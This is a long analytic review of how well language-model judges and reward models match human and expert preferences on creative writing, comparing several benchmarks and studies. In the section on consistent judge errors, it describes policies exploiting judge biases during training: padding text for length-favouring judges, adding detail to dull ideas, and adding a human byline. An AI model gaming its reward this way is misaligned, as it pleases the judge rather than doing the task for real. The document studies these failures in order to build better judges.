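The pairs are also less closely matched in length than the term "length-matched" suggests. English winners average 1,450 words and losers 840, although a few very long winners account for much of this gap, and the medians are 962 and 792. A judge that favours long texts would probably have an advantage on the English half. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, also describes them as length-matched.

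Fourteen zero-shot judges averaged 53.9% across the two languages, which Ying and colleagues call statistically indistinguishable from chance. The best judges did beat chance, however. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would usually score within three points of 50%, but on the English pairs Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude 4 Opus 61.0%. Several others were at chance, including OpenAI's o3 at 48.1%.

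The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, but this average is weak evidence about scalar models in general. One of the four, AceMath-7B, is built to grade mathematics. Its English scores are identical in every genre to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model from another developer, almost certainly because of a copying error. The best of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6% in English. Three generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict scored 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8%. The last score, from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, is the highest in the paper.

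Results varied widely by genre. These are the scores of the 14 zero-shot judges on the English pairs:

| Genre | Average | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Functional documents | 62% | 55% | 74% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 46% | 75% |
| Non-fiction | 56% | 42% | 68% |
| Fiction | 53% | 41% | 71% |
| Role-playing | 50% | 41% | 72% |
| Humour | 49% | 41% | 59% |
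| Scriptwriting | 32% | 17% | 57% |

The judges did better on functional documents such as meeting minutes and product manuals than on fiction. On scripts, 13 of the 14 scored below 50%, so they tended to prefer the script the annotators liked less. The scores imply that there were only about 23 pairs of scripts, so a few odd texts could have misled all the judges at once. Another possible cause is that the annotators' guidelines included checking for stage directions, sound effects and props, while the judges' instructions mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance.

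The lowest score of any reward model in the paper is AceMath-7B's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly every score in that column is a multiple of one eleventh, which implies 11 pairs, although the paper's stated minimum is 20 per category. AceMath-7B therefore got two right, which would happen by luck about 3% of the time. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B got nine right on the same poems. With 21 models and several genres this small, we should expect a few such extremes, and they are weak evidence of how well a model judges poetry.

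### Why zero-shot judges score lower on the second benchmark

The 19-point gap between 73% and 53.9% compares LitBench's best judge with an average over two languages. The best English score on WritingPreferenceBench is 68.7%, only about four points below LitBench's best. But the same models do much worse on WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs than on LitBench. DeepSeek-R1 drops from 71.0% to 49.3%, and o4-mini drops from 70.0% to 56.6%.

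The mix of genres does not explain this, since the judges average only 53% on English fiction.

A more likely cause is that people wrote the LitBench stories, while language models wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench. Amateur writers differ a lot in skill and ideas. Texts from language models tend to be more alike, and judges may favor the style they write in. The crowd study supports this explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on human-written stories but only at chance on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, though disagreement among the readers may account for some of that difference. If this explanation is right, WritingPreferenceBench is the better guide to reinforcement learning, because the judge sees only model-written text during training.

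The labels also differ. Upvotes combine the tastes of many readers, while the annotators followed a detailed guide under which texts score low if they put a subheading on every paragraph or use words like "quantum" where there is no science. Language models often write this way, and a judge that has not seen the guide may well prefer such a text. LitBench's judges, by contrast, used the best of six prompts, some of which specified whose taste to predict. Neither paper separates these causes, but giving the judges the annotators' full guide would be a simple first step.

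### Should a judge reason before its verdict?

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether written reasoning makes a judge more accurate. In LitBench, training a generative reward model to write an explanation before its verdict lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. Ying and colleagues attribute the 81.8% score to written reasoning and suggest that judging taste may require such reasoning.

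The LitBench comparison is the better controlled of the two, because both versions learned from the same preference labels. But the version that reasoned learned to do so by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, and the results may differ for a judge that develops its own reasons. The comparison also doesn't cover zero-shot judges, which all wrote explanations before their verdicts. Those verdicts were more accurate when the explanations discussed plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

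The evidence in WritingPreferenceBench that reasoning helps comes from comparing models that also differ in their training data and base model. Two of the three reasoning models do no better in English than the best scalar model. Among the zero-shot judges in the same paper, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy is only 0.08.

The 81.8% score may not replicate. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 59.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark. The drop might come from different prompts or a different way of reading the model's answers. It is too large to come from a different mix of languages, because the original scores were 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The best method in the newer paper, which writes a list of criteria before judging, scores 63.2%.

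Other comparisons also give little evidence that written reasoning helps a judge. On the writing questions of RMGAP, Zhou and Li report a top score of 68% for a scalar model, while a generative one reached 62%. On LitBench, Li and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 65.1%, below the scalar model UltraRM-13B.

How a judge learns to reason may matter more than whether it reasons. Li and colleagues trained two models on the same 12,000 examples with human critiques from a general dataset. Training the models to imitate the critiques lowered their LitBench scores, from 67.0% to 63.8% for Gemma 3 12B and from 62.8% to 60.5% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and reasons consistent with the human ones gave 65.8% and 63.5%, which is better than imitation but on average no better than the original models. These differences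 are only a few points, but they fit LitBench's finding that imitated reasoning makes a judge of fiction worse.

### Short literary texts in Persian

Two studies of Persian texts show that agreement depends on which quality the judge rates. Half of the texts came from Persian websites and half from GPT-3.5. Most are one sentence long, such as one about love that translates as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes".

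Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, report strong agreement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and people on originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.69 for Claude and from 0.42 to 0.78 for the two annotators.

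On the human-written texts, Claude agreed with people about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, except on elaboration. On GPT-3.5's texts, its agreement was lower for all four qualities, by 0.09 to 0.24. The comparison also favours Claude, because the researchers used the average of the two annotators' scores, which is less noisy than either one's scores. The researchers were the annotators and had also written the questions. GPT-4o was less dependable. Its agreement with people was −0.26 for fluency on the human-written texts, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's sentences higher than human-written ones.

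Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five graduate students rate texts from the same dataset, and added emotion, attractiveness and overall creativity to the qualities being rated. The table gives the average rank correlation between seven judges and the students, where 1 means they ranked the texts in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

| Quality | Human-written texts | GPT-3.5's texts |
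|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Attractiveness is probably the closest of these to a reader's preference, and the judges' scores for it were almost unrelated to people's, with a correlation of 0.07. The students' ratings were not very consistent either, and their average had a reliability of 0.40, which would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.63. Because that limit is far above 0.07, human disagreement explains only part of the judges' low correlation.

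Modarres and colleagues tried to improve the judges with worked examples, majority votes, written rationales and debates between models, but none of these helped consistently. Rewording the questions changed the scores a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's elaboration scores after the rewording correlated at only 0.36 with its scores under the original wording. The number of different words in a text, excluding very common ones, correlated at 0.67 with the students' elaboration ratings. On the human-written texts, this count predicted those ratings significantly better than Claude did.

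## Testing a judge against professional writers

Professionally trained writers agree with one another about prose far more than general readers do, so they set a clearer standard for a judge. Zero-shot judges have mostly failed to meet that standard. On the main benchmark, from 2025, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 41% of the time and OpenAI's o3 64% of the time, while a small reward model trained on professional edits reached 74%. These averages should be read with caution because nobody compared the texts in two of the benchmark's five parts.

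### Fourteen tests of craft

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight people who write, teach or study fiction how they would measure the creativity of a short story. The researchers grouped the 126 answers into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the ending feels earned, and another is whether the story has a subtext.

They then collected 48 stories, averaging 1,400 words. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve more, working from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots and expanding each story until it was about as long as the original. Ten other experts read the stories without knowing who had written them. They were university teachers of writing, literary agents, and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US graduate degree for creative writers. Each story went to three of these experts,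 who applied all 14 tests to it. Each assessment took an expert about half an hour and cost $20.

The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests. Claude's passed 30%, GPT-4's 28% and GPT-3.5's 9%. The experts' agreement on individual tests, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.27 for coherence to 0.66 for both subtext and original themes. They agreed more on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between experts.

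Most of this agreement seems to come from the gap between the magazine's stories and the models' stories. Suppose the experts agreed only on how good each of the four sources was, so that every GPT-4 story, for example, had the same 53% chance of passing the pacing test. The published pass rates would then give an average kappa of about 0.39, almost as high as the measured one. Agreement is higher than this assumption predicts on a few tests, notably original themes, where the measured kappa is 0.66 and the pass rates alone would give 0.43. But overall the data contain little evidence that experts agree on which of two stories by the same model is better, a choice that a judge has to make repeatedly in training.

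The same three models also applied the tests to all 48 stories in place of the experts, listing relevant passages before each answer. Their average kappa with the experts' majority verdict was 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. A judge could have scored well just by passing the *New Yorker* stories and failing the rest, but none of the models did so. On several tests GPT-4's kappa was 0.0, which is what a judge would get by giving every story the same answer.

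Newer models can have the same problem. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) turned the tests into scales from 1 to 10 and used three models to score a large set of stories. One of them, Qwen3-Next-80B, gave a 10 in 93% of cases. They dropped it, but the other two models still agreed only weakly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.21. They also cite a more successful evaluator, which compares each story with a reference text and reaches up to 75% accuracy on pairs. To use it in training, a developer would need a suitable reference for every prompt.

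Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their panel came from "highbrow" literary fiction and that their tests may undervalue a story that keeps to one viewpoint or works within a traditional form.

### The Writing Quality Benchmark

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, except in the Arena part.

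| Part | What the judge compares | Who decided which is better | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories | Two of the 48 stories above, on the same plot | Majority of three experts | 72 |
| LAMP-test | Versions of a machine-written paragraph, before and after editing | Majority of three professional writers | 603 |
| Style Mimic | A famous author's paragraph and an MFA student's imitation | Nobody: the author's counts as better | 150 |
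| Synthetic Mirror | A paragraph of *New Yorker* fiction and an imitation by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nobody: the author's counts as better | 560 |
| LM Arena | Two chatbots' answers to a creative-writing prompt | One visitor to the site | 1,959 |

The table below gives the percentage of comparisons on which each system matched the label. Pangram is a commercial detector of machine-written text, and Skywork is a general-purpose reward model.

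| System | Long stories | LAMP-test | Style Mimic | Synthetic Mirror | LM Arena | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 80.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 99.8 | 51.0 | 74.3 |
| Pangram | 72.6 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 100.0 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| o3 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.1 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 90.3 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 68.8 | 40.3 | 67.3 | 39.5 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
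| o1 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 68.7 | 25.8 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 | 39.2 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 7.5 | 55.4 | 40.9 |

The overall score is a plain average of the five parts, so Synthetic Mirror has a large effect on it. GPT-4o matched the label there only 7.5% of the time, so it nearly always preferred the machine's imitation to the author's paragraph. GPT-4o had written half of the imitations. Without Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o's average rises to 49%, and the trained reward model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four.

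The LAMP-test results count more heavily against using a zero-shot judge as a reward, because professional writers did rank these paragraphs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, o1 and o3 all scored between 38% and 41%. With 603 pairs, random guessing would usually land within four points of 50%, so these judges tended to pick the version the writers liked less. Averaging over more verdicts would not help, since the errors are mostly in the same direction. The cause is probably a preference for machine prose, which is one of several consistent errors in language model judges.

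On the long stories, o3 scored 85.4%, a big improvement on GPT-4o's 56.2%. For each plot, three of the six pairs compare the *New Yorker* story with one written by a model. A system that could only recognise model prose would get those right, guess on the others and score about 75%, which is close to Pangram's score. To reach 85.4%, o3 must also have picked the experts' favourite in at least 70% of the pairs in which models wrote both stories. But there are only 36 such pairs, and o3 may have seen the experts' verdicts in training, since they have been public since the original study.

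Style Mimic has a similar weakness. The best systems score 67–69% on it, but the better text is always a published passage by a well-known author, which a language model may recognise.

No system reached 60% on the Arena votes, which came from ordinary visitors. GPT-4o scored 55.4% on these votes and 56.2% on the stories that experts ranked, so the low scores elsewhere probably don't come only from professional writers having unusual taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the votes are broader and noisier than expert judgments. The judges also had to pick the better-written text, while visitors may have voted for the answer that followed the request more closely. All the scores were well below the 68% that GPT-4.1 reached on Arena battles about all kinds of topics, though the two tests used different judges and prompts.

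### What the trained reward model learned

The researchers trained the reward model on 1,000 paragraphs from LAMP, a collection of machine-written text that professional writers edited and scored from 1 to 10 before and after the edits. The model learned both to pick the edited version of a paragraph and to predict the scores. The best version uses ModernBERT-Large, a much smaller model than Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers also trained.

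In every training pair the raw machine draft is the worse text, so a model can do well by learning to recognize machine prose. The 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror is consistent with this, since Pangram, which detects machine text and doesn't measure quality, scores 100% there. The 67.3% on Style Mimic suggests that the reward model also learned something else, because people wrote both texts in those pairs. But seven versions of Llama trained on the same edits scored only 36–54% on Style Mimic, so models trained on this data do not reliably learn to pick the better of two good human texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues make a similar point about their best model. They retrained it before using it to compare language models with published writers, adding 180 paragraphs of published work and assigning a 10 to each paragraph by an award-winning author and a 7.5 to each by an MFA student.

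A Llama version's overall score rose from 57.6% to 67.3% when it learned to write out reasons like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's along with its verdict. This complicates LitBench's finding that imitated reasoning makes a judge worse. Most of the improvement came from the long stories and Synthetic Mirror, and scores on the other three parts rose by three points or less.

### How often writers side with the higher score

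We can't judge from a benchmark score how far to trust a particular reward, so the researchers ran a further test with nine professional writers from leading MFA programmes. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 short drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models, trained to edit, produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model scored them all. The researchers discarded revisions that scored below the draft. Three writers then ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision.

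On average, the writers ranked the highest-scoring revision 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Choosing the revision by its score rather than at random therefore improved the average rank about three times as much as editing alone did.

Across all pairs of texts, the writers preferred the one with the higher score 66% of the time. The size of the gap between the two scores made a large difference:

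| Gap between the two scores | Writers preferred the higher-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Half a point or less | 55% |
| More than one point | 72% |
| More than three points | 80% |

The 55% has two possible explanations. The texts may be so close in quality that any two writers would disagree about them, which would be fairly harmless in training because it matters little which of two equally good texts gets the reward. Or the reward model may miss differences that writers can see, in which case the policy would get almost no guidance on small improvements.

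In a separate experiment, the researchers undid the professional edits to the LAMP-test paragraphs, reapplied them one at a time, and scored the text after each. A typical paragraph had eight edits, and each one raised the median score by 0.2, so on average the reward model can detect a single edit. In any one comparison, though, a difference of 0.2 points is well inside the range where a writer agrees with the scores only 55% of the time. If all the rollouts in a group score within half a point of each other, GRPO will still scale those differences up to full-sized advantages.

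### Writers and general readers on the same passages

To measure how far professional taste differs from general taste, professional writers and general readers need to judge the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from top American MFA programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from each author. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from the US and UK then compared human passages with machine ones without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

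On quality, the trained writers preferred the human text and the general readers preferred the machine's. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.13 for the writers and 1.82 for the general readers, where a value below 1 favours the human text. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine's text by the odds of choosing the human's, which squares the effect, so 0.13 does not mean a preference of almost eight to one. The writers chose the machine's text about 27% of the time, and the general readers chose it about 57% of the time.

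The writers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. Those values imply that two writers gave the same verdict on about 77% of pairs, and two general readers on about 55%. The writers' kappa is better evidence of shared judgment than the average for the 14 craft tests, which was also 0.41. Every pair here contained one human text and one machine text, so a general preference for human writing raises the agreement expected by chance, which kappa subtracts.

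On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the machine's prose 92.5% of the time, even though the human writers were established authors rather than MFA students. General readers also leaned towards the machine's prose, but not strongly enough to explain this result.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 general readers, and counts each group's majority verdict on each of the 150 pairs. A majority of the writers chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, and a majority of the general readers chose it in 44.0%. The two majorities therefore differed on at least 38.7% of pairs, so a judge that always agreed with the writers' majority could match the general readers' majority on at most 61.3%. A developer who wants a judge of prose has to decide which group it should agree with.

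People's reasons help explain the split. General readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences, complained that the sentences were unbearably long. The writers' explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for general readers, and quoted particular lines more often. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what an image contributed, and they marked passages down for repetition and for explaining too much. Two writers who judged the same pair often praised or criticised the same feature.

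Earlier studies show a similar divide between ordinary readers and experts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two in which ordinary readers rated machine texts above human ones, and two in which literary experts preferred texts by professional authors. Its own analysis finds two main types of reader, one made up largely of non-experts who value accessible text and a rich vocabulary.

The writers chose the machine's passage 58% of the time in a second round, after the researchers had trained GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. General readers chose it 70% of the time, and the writers' kappa rose to 0.67. Pangram flagged 3% of these passages, down from 97% of the earlier ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the writers had penalised the first batch for features that also identify text as machine-written, such as clichés, and that this penalty largely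 disappeared after the extra training.

This result weakens the case for any benchmark or reward model that assumes human text is better. The assumption may be safe when comparing a famous author with a prompted model from 2024. But a judge that relied on it would have disagreed with these 28 writers about most of the passages from the specially trained models.

### Judges from 2026

The gap between judges and experts has narrowed on some tests. Between GPT-4o and o3, agreement rose by 29 points on the long stories and by 60 on Synthetic Mirror. It rose by only about four points on the edited paragraphs and the Arena votes, where the texts are usually more alike. Tests of newer models use other texts and show no clear progress since o3.

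*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* tested several recent models on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, whose labels come from trained annotators. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, or 57.2% when it had a list of criteria to follow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The much smaller Qwen3-32B scored higher than any of these, at 63.9%. With so few pairs, differences of five or six points could be due to chance. Still, these results don't suggest a large improvement over the 53.9% average of the older judges in *Beyond Correctness*.

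In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above those of every model. A judge from the Qwen family gave the human reviews an overall Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490, which implies that it almost never preferred the human text. The judge's scores for whether a review covered the expected papers correlated moderately with the experts' scores (0.55), but it was much worse at judging structure and whether the evidence supported the claims.

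*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested stronger judges, Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, on sections of research papers. The judges preferred a model's version to the published human one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the sections were scored against criteria written by a model, the model's version won every time. The researchers again assumed that the human section was better. If some of the models' sections were clearer, these figures overstate how often the judges were wrong.

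In a study of short fiction, an ordinary agreement rate hid such a preference. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a panel of models as its judge, chosen because its scores correlated at 0.65 with people's on an older set of stories. The researchers then gave it 60 new pairs, each with one story by a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one by a non-reasoning model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven undergraduates, none of them professional writers, judged the same pairs, and any two of them agreed only 54% of the time. The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs. That included 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs, where the students slightly preferred the stories by DeepSeek-V3.

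The students gave 55% of their overall votes to the reasoning models' stories. A judge that picks those stories nearly every time will agree with a typical student about 55% of the time, as often as another student would. That meets the usual standard for human-level agreement, but a policy trained on this judge would mostly learn to write like a reasoning model. The judge also tended to rate stories with shorter sentences as more engaging, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and engagement score.

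Judges can also learn from expert writing directly. *Aligning Autoresearch* adjusted its scoring criteria on a training set of good human sections until they favoured those sections. The new criteria also ranked the human text higher on papers held back for testing. This is encouraging, but the criteria may just detect machine prose, as may the reward model trained on edits. A harder test would be to choose the better of two human sections, or of two by the same model.

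Written criteria may also have limits. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a concept and a second model infer the concept from the labels. Models could convey simple local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. They had more trouble with qualities of a whole text, such as whether a story's world is coherent, though the trend suggests that stronger models may manage these. They did worst on concepts tied to social identity, such as comic voice, where the gains from stronger models level off. People agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts that were hard for models. The study did not compare judges with professional writers, but the MFA writers often gave voice as a reason for their choices. If narrative voice is as hard for a model to put into words as comic voice is, better instructions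 alone may not bring a judge much closer to the writers' choices.

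## Finding the errors a judge makes consistently

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still train very different policies, because a policy can learn to exploit a mistake only if the judge makes it consistently. In creative writing, the best-documented candidate for such a mistake is a strong preference for machine-written prose. General readers also tend to prefer it, so the preference is only partly a mistake, but some judges have a much stronger preference than readers do and barely distinguish one machine-written text from another.

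### Two judges that are right 75% of the time

Two judges with the same agreement rate can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose each picks the better text in 75 out of 100 pairs. The first makes its 25 mistakes at random. The second always picks the longer text, so it is wrong in the 25 pairs where the longer text is worse.

Now the policy writes eight versions of the lighthouse opening. Four are tight, and four are longer because of extra description that makes them worse. Each opening's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the other seven. If openings of the same kind split their comparisons evenly, the average rewards are:

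| Judge | Tight openings | Padded openings |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 79% | 21% |
| Wrong at random 25% of the time | 64% | 36% |
| Always picks the longer text | 21% | 79% |

The random judge still rewards the better openings on average, but the gap between their scores and those of the padded ones is half what a perfect judge would give. A padded opening may win a single group by chance, but over thousands of groups the tight openings score higher. More comparisons will not correct the other judge, because it rewards padding every time.

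The judge that favors longer texts also becomes less accurate as training goes on, although the judge itself does not change. It was right 75% of the time because the longer texts in the test set were usually better. Once the policy has learned to pad, as has happened in some real training runs, longer texts are more often worse. The judge whose errors are random stays at 75%.

Some consistent mistakes are fairly harmless. GPT-4 tended to pick whichever piece of writing came first, but a policy can't exploit this bias because it doesn't control the order, and showing each pair in both orders turns the bias into noise. Mistakes are dangerous when they depend on something the policy can change, such as length, vocabulary or the amount of description.

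### A judge that gave machine stories full marks

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a language model rate the same 200 stories. Half came from r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that LitBench also uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 of the other stories, using different prompts from the same forum.

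The judge was Llama 3.3 70B. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, one quality at a time, because in early tests its scores moved together when it gave all 11 at once. The researchers also collected 441 ratings from 115 people, about 2.2 per story. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written a story. These are the average scores for six of the qualities:

| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
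|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the machine stories slightly higher on 10 of the 11 qualities, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11. On six qualities, including originality and creativity, it gave every machine story a 5.

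A judge like this would be of very little use for training a policy. In GRPO, if every story in a group scores 5, all the advantages are zero and the scores don't change the policy. A fixed bonus for machine prose would also cancel out, because every story in the group would get it. The human raters did see differences among the machine stories, giving them creativity scores with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, though some of that spread is noise from having so few raters.

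The judge's scores for human stories varied more, but they were only weakly related to people's scores. Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise, and highest for elaboration, at 0.31. Without ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge and the people ordered about 62% of story pairs the same way, and 0.01 would mean about half. With about two ratings per story, even a perfect judge would fall well short of 1, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of almost zero for surprise.

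The judge also seems to have understood creativity differently from people. Its creativity scores were most closely related to its scores for elaboration, and unrelated to its scores for surprise. People's creativity ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. A policy could exploit this difference by adding detail to a dull idea.

Predictability may also affect a judge's scores. The judge model tended to give higher scores on every quality to stories whose words it could predict more easily. Among the machine stories alone, however, the relationship was very weak and in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether training on this judge would make a policy's prose more predictable.

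The researchers call the judge's bias self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. The judge may favour text that resembles what it would write. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, cites work in which judges recognised and favoured their own text, and later work that traced this preference partly to how familiar the text was.

The comparison has some weaknesses. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in both English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read the Italian version was comparing machine stories with machine translations, which could have hidden a real difference between the two sets. The study also used only one judge, and newer or proprietary models may behave differently.

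Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a judge had to pick out creative plots by giving them at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. It was far too strict, accepting three of the 150 plots that counted as creative and none of the 150 that did not. Like Llama, which was far too generous, it gave nearly all the texts it judged a single verdict.

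### Is favouring machine prose an error?

If readers like machine-written stories better, a judge that prefers them may be right. The best-known recent evidence is *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, *Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher, by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

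In a study described in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), researchers told every reader that the story was by a person or by an AI, which was false for some readers. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. ChatGPT stories labeled as human got the highest ratings. Both kinds of story appeared with both labels, so the labels do not explain why the ChatGPT stories were rated higher.

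Another 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was the human one. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. A score of 40% across hundreds of readers is well below chance, so people in that experiment tended to mistake ChatGPT's story for the human one. Experience with AI helped them guess correctly, but familiarity with fiction did not.

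The main weakness is that three stories per side are weak evidence about human and machine fiction in general, even though a large sample of readers gives precise ratings of these six texts. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes an informal blind test of fantasy stories with a similar result. The AI stories had a higher average rating than stories by established novelists including Robin Hobb, and an AI story came first.

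These results support part of the objection. A developer who writes for general readers shouldn't treat every preference for machine prose as a mistake, because the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment also leaned slightly towards the machine's passages. The writers in the experiment mostly chose the human passages, so the same preference is an error for a developer who wants to satisfy professional writers.

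But a judge can exaggerate a preference that readers really have, as GPT-4o did when it picked the human paragraph only 7.5% of the time on Synthetic Mirror. A judge that relies on a preference for machine prose can't help choose between two texts by the policy, because both are machine prose.

Models from late 2026 still prefer their own output to better human work. Hong (2026) found this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, with people grading the results by hand. These were research tasks rather than fiction.

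A label saying who wrote a text can reverse a judge's preference. Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a particular style, and sometimes swapped the authorship labels. Both groups favoured texts labelled as human, according to Princeton CDH's *everyone prefers human writers even ai* (2025). A developer should therefore remove authorship labels before judging, and watch for a policy that starts adding a human byline to its stories.

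### Errors that judges share

Using several judges can correct for one judge's bias only if their mistakes differ. In *LitReview Arena*, where experts compared literature reviews, two judges from different developers, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other much more than Qwen agreed with the experts.

| Question | Judge and expert | Two experts | Two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the relevant papers | 59% | 83% | 78% |
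| Supports its claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Has a clear structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Suggests useful research | 62% | 56% | 74% |
| Is more useful overall | 61% | 86% | 75% |

The experts agreed with each other on overall usefulness 86% of the time, so the judge's low score does not come mainly from disagreement among experts. The consensus model used earlier for chat votes implies that the judge picked the experts' consensus answer about 62% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on 53% of pairs. The two judges tested here agreed on 75%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. The researchers suspect that both reward fluent, well-formatted text and overlook whether the cited papers support the claims.

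The scoring explains some of the gap. The judge had to pick a winner, and it got half credit whenever an expert called a tie or rejected both drafts, which pulls its score towards 50%. But it could have matched 75% of the experts' clear verdicts only if well over half of all their verdicts were ties or rejections of both drafts.

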